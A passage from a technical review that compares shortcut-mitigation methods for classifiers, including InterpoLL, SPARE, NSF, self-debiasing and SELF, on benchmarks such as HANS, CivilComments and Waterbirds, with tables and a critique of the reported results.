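It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from finding minority examples. *Mixup*, an older technique, blends random pairs of training examples without any identifier. It scored 69.3% on HANS, achieving more than half of InterpoLL's gain over ERM, and 66.9% on CivilComments, achieving about a third. Mixup also blends the labels of the two examples, so it isn't an exact control. InterpoLL with a randomly chosen "minority" set would be a better one, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

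Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Korakakis and colleagues deleted every MNLI training pair that had high overlap and an entailment label, or a negation and a contradiction label. InterpoLL's lead over ERM on HANS then grew to 17.6 points (71.9% against 54.3%). The deletion creates a new shortcut in the opposite direction, because every remaining high-overlap pair is a non-entailment, but they present the experiment as a test without easy shortcuts.

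InterpoLL is also supposed to remove shortcuts from the learner's internal representations, where other methods tend to leave them. To test this, Korakakis and colleagues measured how easily a small probe could learn to detect word overlap from the representations. The score was 2.7 ± 0.3 for InterpoLL and 2.9 ± 0.3 for ERM, where lower means harder to detect. Some other methods made overlap easier to detect, with scores up to 4.5. InterpoLL avoided that increase, but its 0.2 difference from ERM is too small to show that it removed anything. The same table gives product of experts and Just Train Twice identical scores and deviations for all three shortcuts, which looks like a copying error.

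### The six identifiers

The comparison of identifiers covers MNLI and CivilComments. In the version without an auxiliary model, the learner trains for two epochs, and the examples it gets wrong become the minority set.

| Identifier | HANS | CivilComments, minority | MNLI | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 62.4 | 63.5 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| The learner after two epochs | 75.3 | 73.5 | 84.5 | 84.9 |
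| TinyBERT | 75.6 | 73.9 | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| BERT-base | 75.2 | 73.6 | 84.1 | 84.5 |
| BERT-base, three epochs ("under-trained") | 75.1 | 73.8 | 84.3 | 84.6 |
| BERT-base, strong weight penalty ("regularised") | 74.9 | 73.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| BERT-large | 74.8 | 73.2 | 84.5 | 84.1 |

With the learner's own mistakes, InterpoLL gained 12.9 points on HANS and 10.0 on CivilComments, compared with 13.2 and 10.4 with TinyBERT as the auxiliary. The smaller gains would still have beaten every competing method in the main results.

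This table has no standard deviations, so the only available estimate comes from the main results, where InterpoLL with TinyBERT had a standard deviation of 0.7 on HANS. If the other identifiers vary as much and each figure is an average of five runs, two equally good identifiers could easily differ by a point by chance. The largest gap on HANS is 0.8, so the experiment cannot rank the six identifiers.

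On CivilComments the deviation was only 0.3, the smallest of any method in that column (the others range from 0.7 to 1.4), and five runs can produce an unusually small deviation by luck. If 0.3 is accurate, a gap of about 0.4 is borderline and BERT-large's gap of 0.7 is probably real.

There is one hint that the small gaps reflect a real effect, though it would be a small one. Korakakis and colleagues also measured recall for four of the identifiers. Ranking these four by recall on MNLI gives the same order as ranking them by HANS accuracy: TinyBERT, under-trained, regularised, BERT-large. The order also matches on CivilComments, where two of the recalls are tied.

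Results from different groups vary much more than these six figures do. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned the same BERT-base on MNLI. They measured 52.4% on HANS with ordinary training, ten points below the figure from Korakakis and colleagues, and 63.8% with a product of experts, which had a standard deviation of 4.1 over three runs. If the true variation between runs is closer to 4 points than to 0.7, the comparison could have missed gaps of several points between identifiers.

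The CivilComments figures also differ from those in other work. ERM's average accuracy is 85.2% in the InterpoLL paper, but 92.6% in both Liu and colleagues and Ravuru and Srivastava. The setup must differ somehow, so InterpoLL's 73.9% can be compared only with other figures in the same paper.

The six identifiers are also less varied than they look in the table, because four of them are BERT-base. The learner trained for two epochs and the "under-trained" model, trained for three, are nearly the same network. Korakakis and colleagues cite Utama and colleagues for the under-trained model, but Utama and colleagues weakened their auxiliary quite differently, by training it on a small random subset. Three epochs on the full dataset is an ordinary amount of training for BERT, and Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used the same amount in the first stage of their method, before correcting anything.

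Korakakis and colleagues also did not try stopping the learner after one epoch or after four. Minimax training got worse with fewer than two epochs or more than three, so using the learner's own mistakes may have worked well here partly because two epochs was a good choice.

### Recall without precision

Korakakis and colleagues give recall on four datasets, in per cent:

| Identifier | MNLI | FEVER | QQP | CivilComments |
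|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 95.1 | 97.1 | 94.9 | 96.8 |
| Under-trained | 94.6 | 96.3 | 93.5 | 95.9 |
| Regularised | 94.1 | 96.1 | 92.7 | 95.9 |
| BERT-large | 93.9 | 95.4 | 93.7 | 94.8 |

BERT-base and the learner after two epochs are missing, although the learner's figure would be the most useful. The under-trained model is the closest substitute for the learner, so the learner's recall on MNLI was probably also around 95%, but nobody has published the measurement.

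The InterpoLL paper doesn't report precision for any identifier. High recall alone doesn't show that an identifier is selective, since one that flagged every example would have a recall of 100%. Sanh and colleagues' TinyBERT classified 66.9% of MNLI validation pairs correctly. If the identifier here does about as well on the training set, it misclassifies and therefore flags roughly 130,000 of the 392,000 pairs. If 5% of the pairs, or 19,600, are true minority examples, a recall of 95.1% means about 18,600 correct flags, for a precision of about 14%.

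In the toy model, precision is what counts. If a share p of the minority set is truly minority, the average strength of the shortcut after blending is

$$0.75+0.25\,(1-2p)=1-0.5\,p$$

Perfect precision halves the shortcut, but a precision of 14% only reduces it from 1 to 0.93. Missed minority examples do no harm, because InterpoLL treats them as majority examples and blends them with other minority examples of their class, which leaves (1, −1) unchanged. A 7% reduction seems too small to explain a 13-point gain on HANS. Either precision is much higher than the estimated 14%, or much of the gain comes from the blending itself, as the mixup result also suggests. The second possibility would explain why the choice of identifier made so little difference.

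Measured recall also depends on which examples count as truly minority, and Korakakis and colleagues do not define this. They describe majority groups as "well-represented" and strongly associated with a label, and call everything else minority. CivilComments comes with labels for the identities mentioned, but FEVER and QQP have no standard groups. On MNLI, the number of minority examples could range from hundreds of pairs to a large share of the data. Only 261 pairs contradict the strict version of the overlap shortcut that McCoy and colleagues tested. In 133 of those, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could get them right with a different shortcut. For their analysis of minimax training, Korakakis and Vlachos sorted MNLI examples by hand according to word overlap and label, and Korakakis and colleagues may have done something similar in the later paper.

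The figure for BERT-large is the hardest to understand. A recall of 93.9% means that it correctly classified only about 6% of the minority examples in its training set. But large networks normally end up fitting their training data, and the InterpoLL paper's plots show that an ordinarily trained learner reaches high accuracy on minority training examples by the end of training. BERT-large has three times as many parameters, so it should have fitted those examples even more easily.

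Training may have stopped early. The paper doesn't give the number of epochs for BERT-large, although the plain BERT-base identifier presumably trained for longer than the under-trained one, which had three epochs. The identifiers might also have made their predictions on examples held out of their training, but the paper mentions no such step. Or the definition of a true minority example might depend partly on which examples models get wrong, and then high recall would be expected for every identifier.

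The large identifier at least did no harm, unlike the largest auxiliary in Sanh and colleagues' product of experts. InterpoLL trains at full weight on the examples its identifier gets right and uses the minority set only as a pool to draw from. A strong identifier makes few mistakes, so the pool is smaller, but it only needs to contain enough examples of each class to draw from.

### Whether dropping the auxiliary saves time

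Korakakis and colleagues report that ordinary training on MNLI took four hours, InterpoLL with TinyBERT took five, and Just Train Twice took eight. They do not give a time for the version of InterpoLL without an auxiliary, or say whether the learner starts again from its pretrained weights after the first two epochs.

If the model carries on training, this version adds almost no time, since the only extra work is one pass over the training set to collect the mistakes. If it restarts, the first two epochs are extra training. The paper's training plots run to ten epochs, and if the four hours cover all ten, two epochs take about 48 minutes. Training TinyBERT instead probably takes less time than that, because InterpoLL's entire overhead with TinyBERT was an hour, which includes encoding a second example for every blend. So if the model restarts, dropping the auxiliary would remove the need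 for an extra model but wouldn't save time.

In minimax training, the learner continued from its first three epochs. Korakakis and colleagues credit that work for the version without an auxiliary, so InterpoLL's learner probably continues from its early epochs too. If so, the result is more impressive than it looks, because the learner spent two epochs picking up the shortcut and blending still brought it to within 0.3 points of a learner trained with correction from the start.

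### The label noise test

Korakakis and Vlachos had warned that wrong labels could mislead minimax training, because mislabelled examples have high losses too. InterpoLL's minority set should have the same problem. Korakakis and colleagues tested this by adding 5% label noise to the training data, with these results:

| Method | HANS | CivilComments, minority | MNLI | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
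| ERM | 38.1 | 40.1 | 41.8 | 44.3 |
| Group DRO | 34.7 | 37.7 | 35.9 | 39.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 33.4 | 36.4 | 36.9 | 38.9 |
| Minimax training | 34.3 | 37.3 | 35.1 | 37.9 |
| InterpoLL | 63.9 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 62.8 |

They conclude that InterpoLL is much more resilient than the other methods. But the ERM row is very hard to believe. ERM's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 41.8% with 5% of MNLI's labels wrong, which is about 19,600 labels and leaves more than 370,000 correct. When Oh and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in their image datasets, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell by only four points on Waterbirds and one on CelebA.

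Some of the scores are lower than a model could get without learning anything. Giving the same answer to every HANS pair scores 50%, but ERM scored 38.1%. CivilComments has two labels, so always choosing the more common one would score at least 50%, but ERM scored 44.3%.

The paper does not explain the size of the fall, and describes the noise only as synthetic. Randomly flipping 5% of the labels is very unlikely to cause a fall this large. The noise may have been heavier or more systematic than the description suggests, or the training runs may have failed for another reason. InterpoLL itself lost 20 points on MNLI. There is still reason to expect it to cope better than Just Train Twice, since it never repeats a mislabelled example and gives it at most half the weight in any blend, but this experiment is poor evidence for that. The experiment also doesn't show how well the learner's own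 mistakes work as an identifier under noise, because Korakakis and colleagues did not report noise results for different identifiers.

### Reading the shortcut from the learner's lower layers

Another way to avoid a separate model is to look for the shortcut at an early layer of the learner instead of an early epoch. BERT-base has twelve layers, and the lower ones mostly encode words and syntax, which also make up the known language shortcuts. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) therefore attached a small classifier to the third layer. It trains alongside the learner and predicts the label from that layer's output alone. Its own loss updates only the classifier, not the layers beneath it.

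Let b be the probability that the extra classifier gives to the correct label, and p the learner's probability. Each model's confidence sets the weight of the example in the other's loss:

$$w_{\text{learner}}=\begin{cases}1-b & \text{if } b>0.8\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad w_{\text{extra}}=\begin{cases}p & \text{if } p<0.5\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For the contradiction between "No, not in particular Sir" and "Yes, sir", the extra classifier gave the correct label a probability b of 0.99, so a training pair like this would have a weight of 0.01 in the learner's loss. If b had been 0.79, the pair would have kept its full weight. On MNLI, 18% of the training examples had a b above the threshold.

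The second rule keeps the extra classifier from learning the real task. One MNLI contradiction pairs "He was in tip-top condition" with "well his knees were bothering him yeah", and no simple cue reveals the label. The extra classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.77 without the rule and 0.0 with it. Nam and colleagues used a special loss for the same purpose in Learning from Failure.

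Ghaddar and colleagues also use the extra classifier to find the misleading words within an example. The classifier assigns each word a share of its attention. During training, they add random noise to the third layer's output for each word in proportion to its share, which makes the words with larger shares harder for the layers above to use.

| Version | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.4 |
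| Full method | 83.2 | 71.2 |
| Without the noise | 83.7 | 68.6 |
| Without weights for the learner | 84.0 | 62.8 |
| Without weights for the extra classifier | 81.5 | 64.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the learner's weights, but they only work well if the extra classifier does not learn the real task. The added parts have about half a million parameters in total, versus 110 million for a copy of BERT-base. The classifier runs throughout training, so there is no stopping epoch to choose.

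A layer has to be chosen instead. The third and fourth layers worked about equally well, and the same settings worked for MNLI, FEVER and QQP. But Ghaddar and colleagues chose those settings by accuracy on the misleading test sets, including HANS, and they acknowledge that this assumes some prior knowledge of the shortcuts.

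## SPARE: clustering the network's outputs in the first epochs

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) introduce SPARE ("separate early and resample") in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. SPARE trains a network for an epoch or two, clusters the examples in each class by the network's outputs, and then samples the small clusters more often. InterpoLL and Just Train Twice, by contrast, use only whether an early network's predictions are right or wrong. Yang and colleagues also prove that, in a simple network, majority and minority examples have different outputs early in training.

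### Why early outputs separate the groups

The proof builds on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple functions before complex ones. In *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2020), Hu, Xiao and colleagues showed that a two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model early in training, which makes it much easier to analyse.

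Yang and colleagues treat each input as the sum of three vectors:

$$x_i=v_c+v_s+\xi_i$$

Here v_c is the core feature of class c (the bird), v_s is the shortcut feature (the background), and ξ_i is random noise. The feature vectors are at right angles to each other. The two labels are c = +1 and c = −1, and training minimises the squared error.

A linear model that starts from zero takes its first step in the direction of the sum of all y_i x_i. Every waterbird on water adds the water vector to this sum, and every landbird on water subtracts it, so the model's response to water depends on the difference between the two counts. The theorem extends this to the network. After t steps, its outputs for the core feature alone and the shortcut alone are approximately

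$$f(v_c)\approx A\,t\,c\,\lVert v_c\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n},\qquad f(v_s)\approx A\,t\,c\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

n_c is the number of training examples in class c, n_{c,s} is the number of those with shortcut s, and c′ is the other class. A is a positive constant that depends on the learning rate, the activation function and the input dimension d.

The result holds with high probability for a limited number of early steps, and it requires the number of training examples and the number of hidden units to each exceed d^{1+α}, where α is a constant between 0 and 1/4. Yang and colleagues also assume that the linear approximation still works when the network receives a single feature on its own. They checked this assumption on Colored MNIST, and their result on how the groups separate does not depend on it.

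### What the theorem predicts for Waterbirds

Suppose the bird and the background are equally strong, so that ‖v_c‖² = ‖v_s‖². Ignoring the common factor, the group sizes in Waterbirds give the following outputs, where positive means "waterbird":

| Image | From the bird | From the background | Output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +0.232 | +0.182 | +0.414 | Right |
| Waterbird on land | +0.232 | −0.718 | −0.486 | Wrong |
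| Landbird on water | −0.768 | +0.182 | −0.586 | Right |
| Landbird on land | −0.768 | −0.718 | −1.486 | Right |

The network misclassifies waterbirds on land but gets landbirds on water right, even though both are minority groups. Landbirds are so common that the network learns to recognise them quickly, while water is a weaker cue because fewer images contain it. A set of the network's errors would therefore include only one of the two minority groups.

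This doesn't require the two features to be exactly equal in size. The network misclassifies waterbirds on land once the background's squared size reaches about a third of the bird's (0.232/0.718), and landbirds on water only once it reaches 4.2 times the bird's (0.768/0.182).

The calculation is only an illustration, because real images within a group vary and the usual network for Waterbirds is a pretrained ResNet-50 with a different loss. The table also leaves out the network's bias term, which would push every output towards the more common label, "landbird". Still, the errors in Just Train Twice follow the same pattern, covering 88% of the waterbirds on land and 37% of the landbirds on water.

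Clustering can find both minority groups in this example because the gap between majority and minority outputs is 0.900 among both waterbirds and landbirds. Whether an example is misclassified depends on which side of zero its output falls, but clustering within a class depends only on the gap. Adding the same amount to every output would therefore change the errors but not the clusters.

The asymmetry comes from the class imbalance. With equal classes and 95% majority examples in each, the formulas predict errors on both minority groups once the shortcut is 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* derives the same condition from a different model:

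$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha-1)>\beta^{c}$$

β^s and β^c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α is now the share of majority examples. The same paper tested a ResNet-50 on backgrounds and birds cut out of Waterbirds images of landbirds on land. The network's outputs for the backgrounds settled much faster than those for the birds.

### Later in training

The second theorem describes the end of the nearly linear phase. It uses a feature's *noise-to-signal ratio*, R = σ/‖v‖, which measures how much the feature varies relative to its size. If the classes are balanced and the minority groups are small enough, the core feature's contribution to the output on a majority example is at most about

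$$\sqrt{2}\,\frac{R_s}{R_c}$$

If the shortcut's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the bound is 0.14, on a scale where the labels are +1 and −1. The shortcut already fits the majority examples, which leaves the network little error from which to learn the core feature. For unbalanced classes such as those in Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues rely on experiments.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a two-layer network without the linear approximation and with a standard classification loss. The label depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither predicts it alone. A third input serves as the shortcut. They prove that the network learns the shortcut first, at an exponential rate, and that the shortcut then suppresses learning of the real task. Accuracy approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on minority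 examples.

The proof requires the share of minority examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with a larger share, the network eventually learned the task as well but kept the shortcut. The analysis also implies that the copy in Just Train Twice must train at least until the shortcut dominates.

### Clustering and resampling

SPARE works as follows:

1. Train the network on the full training set for one or two epochs with the ordinary loss.
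2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the network's outputs, for example with k-means, which assigns each example to the nearest cluster centre.
3. Give each example the weight w = 1/(size of its cluster), and raise the weight to a power λ.
4. Train the network with batches drawn in proportion to these weights.

The *silhouette score* sets the number of clusters. It compares a, a point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, with b, its average distance to the nearest other cluster:

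$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the clusters are well separated. The score also guides the choice of λ, which is 2 or 3 for a class that scores below 0.9 and is 1 for other classes.

The choice of λ strongly affects how much each cluster contributes to training. Suppose the clusters matched the true groups, with the waterbirds split into clusters of 1,057 and 56. With λ = 1, both clusters would supply equally many training images. With λ = 2, the small cluster would supply 19 times as many as the large one, and with λ = 3, 356 times as many. Yang and colleagues used λ = 3 on Waterbirds. The real clusters presumably mix the groups, which would reduce the effect.

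They say that λ needs no further tuning, but they cannot have used the score to choose between 2 and 3. The two classes of Waterbirds scored 0.886 and 0.758 and got λ = 3, while those of another dataset, UrbanCars, got λ = 2 with scores between those two, 0.849 and 0.872.

SPARE also used group labels on the benchmarks. Yang and colleagues chose the epoch for clustering by how well the clusters recovered the known groups in the validation set. This takes much less computation than training a final model for every candidate epoch, and the theory narrows the search to the first few epochs. On CelebA, they clustered the network's internal representations instead of its outputs because this gave better worst-group accuracy.

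### Results with one shortcut

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Colored MNIST has five classes here, and 99.5% of its examples are majority examples. GEORGE, from *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), clusters the internal representations of a fully trained network. EIIL, from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021), looks for a split of the data that exposes an early network's reliance on a shortcut. Both then train with group DRO on the groups they find.

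| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 | 62.6 | 47.7 |
| GEORGE | 76.4 | 76.2 | 54.9 |
| EIIL | 72.8 | 83.5 | 81.7 |
| Learning from Failure | 0.0 | 78.0 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.5 | 83.1 | 81.5 |
| SPARE | 83.0 | 91.6 | 90.3 |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 78.5 | 89.9 | 88.9 |

Correct-N-Contrast, the strongest competitor that doesn't use group labels in training, was 5.6, 3.1 and 1.5 points behind SPARE on the three datasets. SPARE was also nearly as fast as ERM on Waterbirds, taking 1 hour 16 minutes compared with 1 hour 12 minutes. Just Train Twice, which enlarges the training set by repeating examples, took just over 9 hours.

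Another experiment on Waterbirds separates the effect of the clusters from the effect of the sampling. Group DRO reached 87.6% with SPARE's clusters, compared with 76.2% with GEORGE's groups and 83.5% with EIIL's, so the choice of groups matters. Just Train Twice's upweighting reached 86.2% with SPARE's clusters and 83.1% with its own error set. This gain is given as 4.5 points in the paper's text but is 3.1 in its tables, and both results have standard deviations of about 3.5 over three runs. SPARE's own sampling added another 5.4 points, so most of its lead over Just Train Twice seems to come from the sampling.

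On CelebA, where the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender, SPARE's groups corresponded most closely to gender, while those found by Just Train Twice and EIIL corresponded most closely to hair colour. SPARE clusters each class separately, which helps here because the rarer label can't form a cluster of its own.

### Two shortcuts at once

UrbanCars is harder because it has two shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built it for *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* by pasting cars onto backgrounds next to another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the label in 95% of training images. The two vary independently, so both match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

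The table shows how far accuracy on each unusual combination falls below average accuracy, in percentage points:

| Method | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Just Train Twice, copy trained for 1 epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, copy trained for 2 epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Group DRO with background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
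| Group DRO with both kinds of label | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| SPARE | 5.3 | 3.1 | 8.9 |

Just Train Twice reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on the other, and the stopping epoch determined which one it reduced. Li and colleagues traced this to the order in which an ordinary network learns the two shortcuts. After one epoch, its predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%, where 50% would mean no reliance. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The early mistakes therefore mostly reveal the background shortcut after one epoch, but the object shortcut becomes easier to detect after two. Group DRO had the same problem when it received true labels for only one shortcut, so the problem isn't limited to methods that use early mistakes.

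Yang and colleagues attribute SPARE's better result to finding more of the minority examples, which then need less extra weight. The theory suggests why an error set would miss some of them. A car with an unusual background may still have a typical object beside it, and the network can classify the image correctly from the car and the object together. But the network's output for that image is lower than for a typical car, and clustering can detect the difference.

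SPARE reaches a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on UrbanCars. The gain of up to 21.1 points reported in the paper's abstract is its lead over Just Train Twice, the next-best method without group labels in training, at 55.8%. The gain of up to 42.9 points reported in the introduction is its lead over Learning from Failure and another method, PGI, both at 34.0%.

The 76.9% is doubtful. Yang and colleagues say they calculate worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by subtracting the largest drop from average accuracy. This gives the published figures for ERM (97.6 − 69.2 = 28.4) and Just Train Twice (95.9 − 40.1 = 55.8), but for SPARE it gives 96.6 − 8.9 = 87.7. At least one of SPARE's figures must be wrong, although either score would beat group DRO's 75.2%.

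### A shortcut nobody had labelled

Yang and colleagues also tried SPARE on Restricted ImageNet, which has photographs in nine broad classes, no known shortcut and no group labels. The clusters for insects showed that the network associated green leaves with insects, and it misclassified many frogs as insects. To measure the effect, they then labelled the backgrounds of the insect and frog photographs by hand. Recall refers to the training examples, and the other columns give test accuracy, all in per cent.

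| Method | Recall | Average | Insect minority | Frog minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 96.0 | 91.7 | 80.8 |
| EIIL | 78.8 | 93.1 | 88.3 | 69.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 82.6 | 92.8 | 75.0 | 92.3 |
| GEORGE | 85.4 | 94.8 | 89.4 | 80.8 |
| SPARE | 92.8 | 95.4 | 92.9 | 92.3 |

SPARE was the only method in the table that improved both minority groups, but the frog result may depend on very few images. All the accuracies in the frog column are consistent with a test group of 26 frogs, in which case SPARE's gain of 11.5 points over ERM would be three more images classified correctly.

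At epoch 8, the network correctly classified essentially all of the 18,974 insects in one cluster and 36% of the 7,026 in the other. An error set would therefore have omitted about 2,500 images from the second cluster, because the network classified them correctly.

Yang and colleagues inspected the clusters at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8 by eye. According to the appendix, they chose among these epochs based on the final model's average accuracy on the test set. Choosing this way requires no group labels, but it makes the test results slightly optimistic.

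### Let Samples Speak: distances in a trained network

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) also use the way examples cluster, but in a fully trained network, as Kumar does with blurred images. Their method, NSF ("neutralizing spurious features"), averages the network's internal representations over each class and flags an example if its representation is closer to another class's average than to its own.

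In their model of the data, the core feature is +1 or −1, the shortcut is +B or −B, and a share ρ of the examples belongs to the majority. The rule separates the groups exactly when

$$(2\rho-1)B^2>1$$

With 95% majority examples, B² must exceed 1.11. This is the same threshold as for early mistakes with balanced classes. The two signals are closely related because, when the classes are equal in size, the first step of a linear model points along the difference between the class averages. But a class average does not depend on how many examples the class contains, so in this model the imbalance that keeps landbirds on water out of an early error set would make no difference to NSF.

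NSF next averages the centres of the flagged and unflagged examples in each class, which cancels the shortcut. It learns to rescale the representation so that examples move towards this corrected centre, and then retrains only the final classifier on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged examples. The repair takes seconds once the ordinary network is ready. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, including results on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays:

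| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | NSF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.1 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 88.9 |
| MNLI | 68.1 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.1 | 69.3 | 79.5 | 69.9 |
| CheXpert | 31.2 | 60.4 | 70.2 | 74.5 |

NSF beat Just Train Twice on every dataset, though by only half a point on MNLI. On CivilComments it led by ten points, but its average accuracy was lower, 87.2% compared with 91.1%. NSF has not been compared directly with SPARE, whose published figures are about the same as NSF's on Waterbirds and six points higher on CelebA.

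The flagged groups matter to the result. When Li, Liu and colleagues replaced them with random examples while learning the rescaling, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 74.0%, barely above ERM's. However, they learned the rescaling from images in the Waterbirds validation set, where minority images are much more common than in the training set.

Neither paper tested its method with added label errors. A landbird with the label "waterbird" would probably lie near the landbird average, so NSF would flag it. But the final classifier trains only on flagged examples that move closer to their own class after the rescaling, which should exclude many mislabelled images. If the shortcut is so weak that B² is below the threshold, no minority example lies closer to the wrong class, and NSF has nothing to flag.

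## SELF and XRM: disagreements and errors on held-out examples

RAD and NSF both repair a trained network by retraining only its last layer. This can work only if the rest of the network already represents the real feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds and then replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

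| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% majority examples | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% majority examples | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% majority examples | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any minority images recognised the birds almost as well as one trained on birds alone. It had learned the real feature, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

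These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may already have learned about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a digit in the top half, which served as the shortcut, and another picture below. When the digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet a new linear classifier, fitted to the network's internal representation on balanced data, recovered the real feature well if the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing. It failed with cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than digits, but it worked there too when 1% of the network's training examples came from minority groups.

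Their repair method, *deep feature reweighting*, trains a network normally, discards its last layer and fits a new one on held-out examples with equal numbers from each group. It reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. A network can lose useful information before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by fitting the new classifier to features from all layers.

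Deep feature reweighting still needs group labels to balance the held-out set. LaBonte and colleagues first tried balancing only the classes, which doesn't require group labels. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 80.4%, close to the 81.8% they measured with balanced groups, but on CelebA it was 73.7%, compared with 87.0% with balanced groups.

Group sizes explain much of this difference. In the CivilComments validation data, 58% of toxic comments mention an identity, so after class balancing this worst group makes up 29% of the examples, close to the 25% it would have if all four groups were the same size. In CelebA, class balancing raises the share of blond men to only 3%. MNLI's classes are already balanced, but its two worst groups, entailment pairs and neutral pairs that contain a negation, together make up less than 2% of the data.

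### Four ways to choose the examples

SELF ("selective last-layer finetuning") looks for a better-balanced set by choosing 20, 100 or 500 held-out examples. It then adjusts the existing last layer on them, with the classes balanced, instead of fitting a new one from scratch. LaBonte and colleagues compared four selection rules:

- **Errors of the final model:** the examples with the highest loss under the fully trained network.
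- **Errors of the early-stopped model:** the same, using a checkpoint saved 10%, 20% or 50% of the way through training.
- **Disagreement under dropout:** the examples whose predicted probabilities change most when the last layer runs with many of its inputs randomly switched off.
- **Disagreement with the early-stopped model:** the examples on which the early checkpoint and the final model give the most different probabilities.

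The early checkpoint comes from the learner's own training run, so none of these rules requires training a second model. The disagreement rules also need class labels only for the chosen examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Examples used for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM with balanced classes) | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
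| Random selection | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| Errors of the final model | 92.6 | 83.0 | 62.7 | 72.2 |
| Errors of the early-stopped model | 92.2 | 80.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| Disagreement under dropout | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.9 | 68.7 |
| Disagreement, early-stopped and final | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| Deep feature reweighting (uses group labels) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

The choice of rule made little difference on Waterbirds, where half the held-out images are minority examples anyway. On CivilComments, selecting by disagreement with the early-stopped model did almost as well as random selection, and both error rules did far worse. On MNLI, by contrast, selecting the early-stopped model's errors did best and random selection did worst.

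Random selection does well on CivilComments because class balancing already nearly balances the groups, so a selection rule can't improve the balance much and could easily make it worse. On MNLI, a random sample of 500 pairs contains only about nine from the worst groups. Early errors beat disagreement by 2.6 points there, but this may be chance, since the standard deviations are 1.2 and 2.5 points. On CivilComments, disagreement beat early errors by 13 points. That difference is probably real, although the results for early errors varied by 7.6 points between runs.

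SELF uses group labels for tuning. LaBonte and colleagues used half of the validation set to choose the number of examples, the learning rate and the checkpoint, though SELF still worked well with 1% of those labels. This tuning may partly explain why random selection beat class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set by 6.5 points on CelebA.

### When the early model is less biased

Just Train Twice relies on the early model making more mistakes on the worst group than the final model does. In the SELF experiments on CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell during training, so selecting the early checkpoint's errors missed examples that only the final model got wrong.

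Disagreement does not depend on which model is more biased. To show why, LaBonte and colleagues assume that both models compute the same features and differ only in how their last layers weight them. Leaving out irrelevant features, a model's output is

$$f(x)=\alpha\,\phi_{\text{core}}(x)+\beta\,\phi_{\text{shortcut}}(x)$$

where φ_core and φ_shortcut measure the real feature and the shortcut. If α + β is the same for both models, the difference between their outputs is

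$$|f_{\text{early}}-f_{\text{final}}|=|\beta_{\text{early}}-\beta_{\text{final}}|\cdot|\phi_{\text{core}}-\phi_{\text{shortcut}}|$$

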